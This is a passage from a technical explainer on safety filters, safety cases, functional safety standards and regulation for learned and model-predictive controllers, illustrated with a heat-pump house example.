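The filter requires at least about 4.5 kW of heating, so it would not have changed a proposal of 6 kW. An engineer can check this by hand without knowing why the policy proposed turning the heating off.

A control barrier function makes the correction more gradual. It is a number h that is positive or zero while the system is safe, such as h = T − 20 for the lower temperature limit. The filter makes the smallest change to the action that satisfies

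h(next) ≥ (1 − η) · h(now)

where η is between 0 and 1. With η = 1, the house may fall all the way to 20 °C in a single step. With η = 0.5, it may lose only half of its remaining distance from the limit. At 20.8 °C, the filter would therefore require at least 1.2 kW with η = 1 and 3.2 kW with η = 0.5.

Engineers have to know how the action affects h over the next step and whether the equipment is always strong enough to satisfy the condition. In the example house it isn't, because even 10 kW cannot hold 20 °C when it is below −20 °C outdoors.

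### Looking further ahead

Suppose it is −16 °C outside and the forecast is for four hours at −24 °C. At −24 °C, a house at 20 °C loses 11 kW, 1 kW more than the heat pump can supply. If the house starts the cold spell at 20 °C, it will cool to about 19.3 °C by the end, even with the heat pump at full power. To stay at or above 20 °C, it has to start at 20.9 °C. At −16 °C the heat pump has only about 1 kW to spare, so it must run at full power for about five hours beforehand. A one-step filter would detect no problem until the cold spell began, when no permitted action could keep the house at 20 °C.

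A predictive safety filter solves this problem by planning over a longer horizon:

minimise (q(0) − q(proposed))²

subject to the house equation, 20 ≤ T(k) ≤ 21 and 0 ≤ q(k) ≤ 10 at every step

The plan must also end in a state from which a known fallback can keep the house within its limits. For a machine that moves gravel and soil, *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) requires the plan to end where the vehicle can still stop before reaching an obstacle.

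This is an MPC problem with a different cost function, which penalises departures from the policy's proposal instead of electricity and discomfort. Engineers can inspect its plans and shadow prices in the same way. They also need the same kinds of information, including a model and a forecast. The problem sometimes has no solution. For example, if the cold spell lasted five hours, the house would have to start at 21.2 °C, above its upper limit.

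If the filter minimises only the immediate correction, it may repeatedly let the policy approach a limit and then correct it abruptly. This behaviour, called chattering, wears out equipment. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, reduced chattering on a small drone by more than a factor of four by minimising corrections over several future steps.

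### The model returns

Someone who chose model-free RL to avoid modelling the house still needs a model for the filter. The best reason not to use MPC for everything instead is that the filter's model can leave out a lot. To keep the example house above 20 °C, the filter needs the building's heat capacity and thermal resistance, but not the heat pump's efficiency or the electricity price.

Simple arithmetic is enough to enforce some limits. A battery's charge depends on what goes in and out, and *Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch* (2026) proves that its filter keeps the charge within limits whatever the neural network's parameters are. In a seven-day simulation, the filtered network's costs were 6.9% higher than MPC's, but it took 0.11 seconds per decision, compared with 2.7 seconds for MPC.

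*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that holds a learned policy to an energy budget. When a grid operator asks a building to use less energy for several hours, the filter divides the energy left in the budget by the time left and keeps the policy close to that average. The filter needs no thermal model. In a one-month simulation of an apartment bedroom, the policy met every request only when filtered. The filter raised the policy's energy cost by about 7% and comfort violations by 3%.

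A budget filter enforces the grid operator's limit but does not protect the occupants' comfort. In the example house, supplying 4.5 kW of heat takes 1.5 kW of electricity. If the grid operator allows only 1 kW, no action satisfies both the grid limit and the comfort limit, so someone has to decide beforehand which one takes priority.

Power grids are harder to model because the information belongs to several companies. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) lists as an open problem how to reduce the information that network operators and the companies managing small generators must exchange. It adds that nobody yet knows how much safety filters would limit the services these generators can provide. Researchers have also tried to learn the filter without a plant model. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for this approach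 from three simulated systems.

### When the guarantee fails

A filter's guarantee holds only while disturbances and model errors stay within the bounds its designers assumed. Suppose they allow for an open window that removes 1 kW of heat, which cools the example house by an extra 0.2 °C in an hour. The filter then aims for 20.2 °C and raises the policy's proposal to 5.5 kW instead of 4.5 kW. If two open windows remove 2 kW, the house still falls to 19.8 °C. The guarantee also fails if the thermometer reads too high, unless the filter has its own sensor.

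Learned models make it harder to choose the margin. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) gave simulated drones margins that covered about 95% of the model's errors under the controller that had supplied its training data. Under newly trained policies, coverage fell as low as 3%. The original controller had rarely varied its actions independently of the situation, so the model had learned the effects of those actions badly. For one of a drone's four motors, even the direction of the effect was wrong. The first neural networks at the cooling plants had a similar fault.

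Collecting data with larger random variations in the actions restored coverage to 88–96% on the drone tasks. Simply enlarging the margins to suit the new policies required making them 5 to 13 times larger, which left the filter too little room to act.

Retraining a policy can therefore invalidate an unchanged filter. The battery filter avoids this because its proof doesn't depend on the policy. Without such a proof, engineers have to test the policy and filter together again. Kushwaha and Biron did this with new simulated runs. Of 120 policies trained by other methods, 78 passed on their own and 114 passed with a filter added.

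### Frequent interventions

A filter that intervenes often can degrade performance. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) evaluated a filter that accepted a network's plan only if the plan's predicted cost passed a strict check. For a simulated robot arm, the filter accepted 4.4% of the plans, so the network rarely controlled the arm. A more tolerant check raised the acceptance rate to 97.1%, with no constraint violations in the standard tests.

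Corrections can also lead the policy into situations that were not in its training. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) found that a barrier-function filter often pushed robots into unfamiliar states from which their policies had difficulty recovering. A filter that slowed the robot but kept it on its intended path had a 37% higher success rate.

Training the policy with its filter in place can reduce this problem. *FAITH* (2026) found that performance fell when training left out the filter's effects. But if the filter turns many different proposals into the same action, the learning algorithm has no basis for ranking them. This stalled 4 of 10 training runs in one of Kushwaha and Biron's tests, until they added a penalty for needing correction.

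A controller's good safety record may also be due entirely to its filter. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026), which studies simulated building control, calls this "filter masking", where a policy that has learned nothing about staying safe can still score well on the usual measures. Anyone assessing a filtered controller should therefore check how often, and by how much, the filter changed its actions. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) calculated the corrections a filter would have made to automated vehicles' actions, without applying them. Its measure of these corrections was 1.3% for the best policy trained with a barrier function in its reward, and 10.0% for a policy trained with a simple distance penalty.

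### What an engineer can now read

With a filter, an engineer can read the limits on an opaque controller and change them without retraining it. If the occupants want at least 20.5 °C, the engineer edits one number and the filter applies it at the next step. The log also helps trace faults because it contains both the proposed and the executed action. If corrections become twice as frequent as last winter, the engineer has reason to check the sensors, the house model and the policy.

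Some attempts to make filters less restrictive also make them less readable, because an engineer can no longer tell from the settings file exactly when the filter will act. Elnagdi (2026), in *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, found that fixed filters often made robots too cautious, and trained a second policy to adjust the filter's settings during operation. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) relaxes the filter when the main policy is confident. In early tests with small race cars, this matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter in familiar conditions and the safety of the most cautious one in unfamiliar ones.

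Even a fixed filter does not show how the policy behaves between the limits. A policy could keep the example house at 21 °C all day without the filter ever correcting it. With a comfort weight of $0.20 per degree-hour, this would cost the household about $5 a day more than staying at 20 °C, nearly all of it in discomfort. To find out why, or to stop it without tightening the limits, the engineer would still have to work on the policy itself.

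## What do safety cases, standards and regulators ask for?

Safety standards mostly require evidence that dangerous failures are rare enough, and rarely require the controller to be interpretable. If a plant has separate protective equipment, an assessor may need to know little about how the optimising controller chooses actions. Interpretability matters more when the controller must be safe on its own, or when people supervise or change it.

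Engineers present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. For the example house, the broad claim might be that the heating circuit won't burst. Two of the narrower claims don't depend on the learned policy's parameters. One is that the policy can only send temperature setpoints, which an assessor can check in the wiring and software settings. The other is that a relief valve opens at 3 bar whatever the policy does, which a technician can test.

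### Functional safety and integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. It covers a valve that must open when a sensor detects high pressure, but not a thick pipe wall. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, and it has specialised versions for machinery, process plants and nuclear power.

In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that has to open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. A hazard analysis determines what this safety function must do. A risk assessment determines how dependable it must be, which in this case means reducing the risk by a factor of 150. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs):

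| Level | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The last column is for functions that act continuously or often. For a function that acts rarely, the risk reduction factor is easier to use. Suppose accidents would kill one person about every 10 years without protection. A SIL 1 function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 would lengthen that interval to about 800 years.

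A SIL belongs to a whole safety function, including its sensor, logic and valve, so a neural network can't have one by itself.

IEC 61508 covers two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures happen when parts degrade, for example when a relay sticks. Systematic failures come from mistakes in the specification, software, maintenance or later modifications. Software doesn't wear out, so a bad decision by a learned policy is normally a systematic failure.

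IEC summarises a study by the UK's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The main cause was the specification in 44% of incidents, changes after commissioning in 20%, design in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation in 6%. The sample is small, but the first two figures are relevant to reward flexibility. A reward or cost function that omits something important is a specification mistake, whichever method optimises it. A controller whose weights anyone can edit in a minute is also easy to change after commissioning without checking the result.

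### Why testing alone falls short

Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is exp(−λt). An engineer who wants to claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour with 95% confidence needs a test that a controller with exactly that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

exp(−10⁻⁵ · t) = 0.05

t = ln(20) / 10⁻⁵ ≈ 300,000 hours

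That is 34 years without a dangerous failure to reach the least demanding level in the table. If one failure occurs during the test, the engineer needs about 474,000 hours, or 54 years. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest failure rate that anyone can claim for a safety system in continuous use. Showing this by testing alone would take about 340,000 years.

The field trials of RL are much too short to support such claims. The RL trial in Indiana lasted 23 days. Even without a dangerous failure, a trial of that length would show only that such failures happen less than about once every eight days.

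A hundred identical plants could together collect 300,000 hours in about four months if they all ran the same software in conditions similar to its future use. But if retraining changes the policy every night and the engineer treats each version as new, no version has more than 24 hours of evidence.

Simulation can supply the hours, but the engineer has to show that the simulator is accurate enough. The Darmstadt policy did much worse on the real plant than in a calibrated simulator.

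A simple protective device is much easier to test. To show with 95% confidence that a temperature cut-out fails less than once in 80 activations, a technician has to heat its sensor past the limit about 240 times without a failure, which could take a few days on a workbench. The technician also knows that the cut-out responds only to that temperature, so they don't have to repeat the test for every combination of weather, electricity price and time of day. A policy with 20 inputs may respond to any of those combinations. Being able to read how a device works therefore reduces the testing it needs.

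### Keeping protection separate from optimisation

Plants usually avoid the problem by keeping their safety functions separate from the controller that runs the process. InstrumentationTools' *Process control systems* recommends making the two sufficiently independent and claiming no fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for the control system. Designers should therefore protect the plant on the assumption that the ordinary controller could fail dangerously about once every 11 years.

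This applies to any ordinary controller, whether it uses rules, MPC or RL. An MPC controller with a clear model and cost function gets no extra credit unless its designers develop it as a safety system. They rarely have reason to, because HSE recommends simple protective measures over complex ones, and a pressure switch is simpler than an optimiser. MPC and RL are therefore often both outside the safety function, and differences in their readability matter more to the people who operate and maintain the plant than to the safety assessor.

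A controller outside the safety function can still make an accident more likely. Suppose the relief system on a boiler fails once in 80 activations. If the old controller lets the pressure get high enough to activate the relief system once every 10 years, the boiler ruptures about once every 800 years. A new controller that saves energy by running closer to the pressure limit might activate it once a year. With the same relief system, the boiler would then rupture about once every 80 years.

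Both MPC and RL can have this effect, because the cheapest operating point is often next to a limit. The penicillin policy, for example, settled just above its biomass limit. Operators can detect the problem without understanding the controller, by counting how often the protection activates. To reduce these activations, they need either a wider margin in the controller's limits or an explanation of why the controller keeps approaching them.

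### ISO/IEC's report on AI in safety functions

Older functional safety standards barely cover machine learning, and some forbid it. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions used to protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design and develop safety functions.

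The report includes an example scheme that sorts these uses into levels. The heating examples in the table are illustrations:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions inside a safety system | A network decides when to shut down a boiler |
| A2 | Supports a safety system without making its decisions | A network diagnoses faults in the shutdown system |
| B | Helps develop a safety system | Software proposes the shutdown threshold |
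| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A policy changes how often the relief valve opens |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A policy adjusts room temperatures on a fully isolated circuit |

Most of the learned controllers in building trials would probably be at level C or D. The controller in Indiana continued to learn every midnight while in operation. In their example scheme, ISO/IEC allow this only at level D and require training at the other levels to finish during development.

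The scheme also divides technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no known methods reduce the risk enough. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of TR 5469, explains how readability affects the class. If engineers set a model's parameters by hand, or can analyse and verify the ones a program has learned, they may be able to treat the model as Class I. Many neural networks are too complex to analyse and verify in this way.

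An MPC controller with a few physical parameters has an advantage here because an engineer can compare a parameter such as heat capacity with measurements. The optimiser also needs checking, because its solver may stop at a poor plan.

### What TR 5469 recommends on transparency

ISO/IEC define an explainable system as one that can express the important factors behind its results in a way people understand. They define a transparent system as one whose stakeholders have appropriate information about its internal processes.

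TR 5469 recommends evaluating and documenting how interpretable a model is, including whether its explanations are correct, complete, reproducible and suited to their audience. It sets no minimum level of interpretability. ISO/IEC consider it impractical for now to require a sufficient explanation of every decision a Class II system makes. They also share Rudin's concern that a clear explanation can be wrong.

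When engineers can't explain how a model works, they can assess how its developers built it. For each hazard, they check whether the training and test data contain enough examples and cover its variations, and whether small changes in the inputs change the result. This is more practical than explaining a large network, but it gives only indirect evidence about what the network learned.

The report also identifies a problem that better test data can't fully solve. Extra training data for one hazard may change how a machine-learning model handles another. In conventional software, engineers usually design and test the protection against each hazard separately.

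Human supervision can introduce risks of its own. ISO/IEC give the example of a driver who doesn't know the road is icy and takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too cautiously. An operator might make the same mistake by overriding the greenhouse controller when it starts cooling before the sun comes out. In both cases the controller's action is sensible, and a short explanation could prevent a harmful override.

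ISO and IEC are replacing TR 5469 with TS 22440, a series with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Experts in AI and functional safety are writing it together, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. BSI gives as one reason for the project that existing standards don't fully cover AI. Engineers will use the new requirements alongside those standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry by DIN, the German standards body. The comment period for the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, closed in April 2026. A draft can still change, so a supplier who promises compliance with TS 22440 should specify which version.

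### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

TR 5469 covers AI in general. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues at the University of York (2025) present AMLAS-RL, a process specifically for RL, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. They illustrate it with a simulated delivery vehicle. They adapted AMLAS-RL from AMLAS, an earlier method for building safety cases for machine learning. AMLAS suits models that learn from labelled examples.

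The vehicle has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in eight unsafe zones. It receives 48 distance readings and sets the speeds of its two wheels. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one each time step.

| Stage | Task | Vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Decide what the RL component must do for the whole system to be safe | Set limits on failed missions, time in unsafe zones and collisions |
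| 2. Safety requirements | Translate these into requirements for the RL component | Keep them unchanged, because RL controls the whole vehicle |
| 3. Data management | Specify the simulator and plan the training, testing and verification | Place the objects at random and plan extra tests close to the obstacle |
| 4. Model learning | Design the reward, train the policy and test it | Reward progress and penalise unsafe zones and collisions |
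| 5. Verification | Have an independent team test the policy | Run random tests, difficult tests and a mathematical check |
| 6. Deployment | Test the policy within the complete system and record failures | Check whether the goods survive the whole delivery |

Each stage adds part of the argument and evidence for the safety case. If a test fails, the team returns to an earlier stage. The independent team writes its verification plan in stage 3 and keeps it from the developers, so they can't tune the policy to pass those particular tests.

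The stage 1 requirements are that the vehicle reaches its goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions, spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. A real delivery company would presumably want far fewer collisions, but these numbers are enough to show how the process works.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
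|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 in any mission | At most 10% |
| 1,000 tests by the developers | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| 500 random tests by the independent team | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| 250 tests starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Mathematical check | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

For the mathematical check, the independent team ran 5,000 simulated missions, estimated the probabilities of moving between simplified states, and used software to calculate the chance of each outcome.

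Imrie and colleagues conclude that the policy met the requirements in the random tests but not when it started near the obstacle, so they recommend returning to stage 3. The developers' tests had missed this weakness, which is a good argument for using an independent team.

The evidence that the policy passed the other tests is weaker than it appears. With 1,000 tests, the 95% confidence interval around 60.2% runs from about 57% to 63%, so the true success rate could easily be below the required 60%. The results for unsafe zones are averages, but the requirement limits every mission. Many missions could exceed 20 steps even though the average is 15.9.

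### Where the reward function belongs

In AMLAS-RL, developers fix the safety requirements before they design the reward function in stage 4. The independent team then tests the policy against those requirements, so a high reward is not enough to pass. This order protects against reward hacking, where a policy earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which might earn a high reward but damage the goods.

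The order isn't perfect, because the reward also influences which situations the policy explores during training, and so affects the data requirements the team settled in stage 3. Imrie and colleagues plan to study this overlap.

To change the comfort weight of a learned policy, developers would repeat stage 4 and every later stage, though the safety requirements could stay the same. With MPC, they could skip the training but would still need to repeat the verification, so MPC's reward flexibility shortens development more than it shortens safety testing.

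Two errors in the published example show why someone should also read the formulas. The reward formula subtracts penalties that already have minus signs, so as printed it would reward collisions. In the mathematical check, the formula meant to require the vehicle to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions uses the code for a collision instead. The reported results suggest that the software used the intended versions. But if the second error had been in the software, the check would have tested for the wrong behaviour, however many missions the team simulated. An assessor can find both errors without understanding the neural network.

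The York team has not yet demonstrated AMLAS-RL on hardware. The vehicle failed stage 5, so the team describes stage 6 only hypothetically. They plan to repeat the example with a physical robot trained in simulation, which would test how the process handles the simulation-to-reality gap. They also cite an earlier safety case for an RL component on a small physical car, but its developers applied only three of the original AMLAS stages, and did so after building the component.

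### Guidance for critical infrastructure

In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance with seven other agencies from North America, Europe and New Zealand. The guidance is for organisations that run critical infrastructure and covers AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment.

The agencies list a lack of explainability among the main risks. If nobody understands how a model reaches its decisions, staff may find it harder to diagnose errors, correct them and audit the system. They warn that this can lengthen recovery after a failure and reduce safety. They recommend interpretable models or explanation tools where possible, but leave open whether these tools, which mainly help developers, would be adequate for operational technology.

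They also recommend that every process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance what level of performance or safety triggers the switch, as the Darmstadt team did with its tank temperature limits.

Reverting to manual control works only if someone still knows how to run the plant, for example how to balance the heating circuits by hand. The agencies warn that staff can lose this skill if they rely on AI, and recommend continued training, including checking the AI's output against other sensors.

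The agencies advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without human involvement. This advice would be difficult to follow literally with the controllers in building trials. The Darmstadt policy makes 480 decisions a day, and a person who had to approve each one would probably soon stop reading them. For systems that control equipment directly, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, separate sensors or changes of state to decide when a person should intervene. In the example house, the policy could adjust the temperature freely between 20 and 21 °C but would need approval to turn the heating off for more than three hours.

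The guidance mainly concerns machine learning, including RL, and large language models. The agencies think large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for operational technology. The guidance may also apply to systems that use statistical models or conventional logic, so it may partly cover an MPC controller with a physical model. The agencies also suggest checking whether an established technology would meet the need before adopting AI. For many buildings, this would mean correcting the existing control rules first.

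### Which duties are binding?

The nine agencies' guidance is voluntary, and TR 5469 only provides information. IEC 61508 is not a law either, but IEC notes that safety regulators use international standards to judge what is reasonable practice. A company that does not follow the standard may therefore have to show that its own method is at least as good. Contracts can also make a standard binding.

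The European Union's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk systems must have risk management, automatic logs and human oversight, and must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. A supplier who could offer no help with interpreting a controller's decisions would therefore have difficulty complying, although the Act does not require a neural network itself to be readable.

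An optimising controller outside the safety function may not count as a safety component under the Act. But the Act's definition of a safety component also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so a controller with separate protection may still count as one. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people. A policy trained by RL clearly counts as AI, but it is less clear whether an MPC controller with a hand-built model does.

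The requirements for these high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Anyone planning to install such a system will need to check which date applies.

Energy regulators mostly regulate the company and its service, whatever software it uses. In the United States, the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) are mandatory for the organisations that run the high-voltage grid, and they can't use an unreadable controller as an excuse for a breach. Ofgem, the energy regulator in Great Britain, published advisory guidance on the ethical use of AI in 2025, but energy companies must still meet the conditions of their licences. Neither set of rules would normally apply to the owner of a single house with a heat pump.

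### Do reviewers need to understand the controller?

Reviewers can often do without interpretability if the controller has little power to cause harm. If a relief valve protects the boiler and a fallback thermostat keeps the pipes from freezing, reviewers can test both devices, check that the policy can't disable them, and count how often they activate. AMLAS-RL similarly sets requirements for the vehicle's behavior rather than for how its network works.

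An assessor can also read a controller and miss its faults. Specialists wrote the Guideline 36 rules that generated requests for hotter water from warm rooms, and Ruddick's team installed a readable decision tree for controlling a battery that bought electricity unnecessarily in spring. An assessor would have learned more by testing both controllers in the right conditions than by reading and approving them.

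But test results only show how a controller behaves in conditions like those tested, and an assessor needs a reason to think the results hold elsewhere. An explicit model, such as the house equation, can provide that reason. For a learned policy, the assessor must rely on more simulated tests or on a safety filter whose model people can read and check.

Neither testing nor explanation methods are currently adequate for demanding uses in which a neural network has to perform a safety function itself. Testing takes too long, and explanation methods are too unreliable to compensate for incomplete testing. A simple device that people can both understand and test is usually the better choice.

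Plant operators need more than the assessor does. After an accident, investigators can replay a neural network's recorded inputs to reproduce its action, then vary the inputs one at a time to see which ones change it. This may identify a faulty sensor, which a technician can replace. If the policy itself was at fault, the team has to retrain it, and the safety case for the old version is not enough to justify using the new one.
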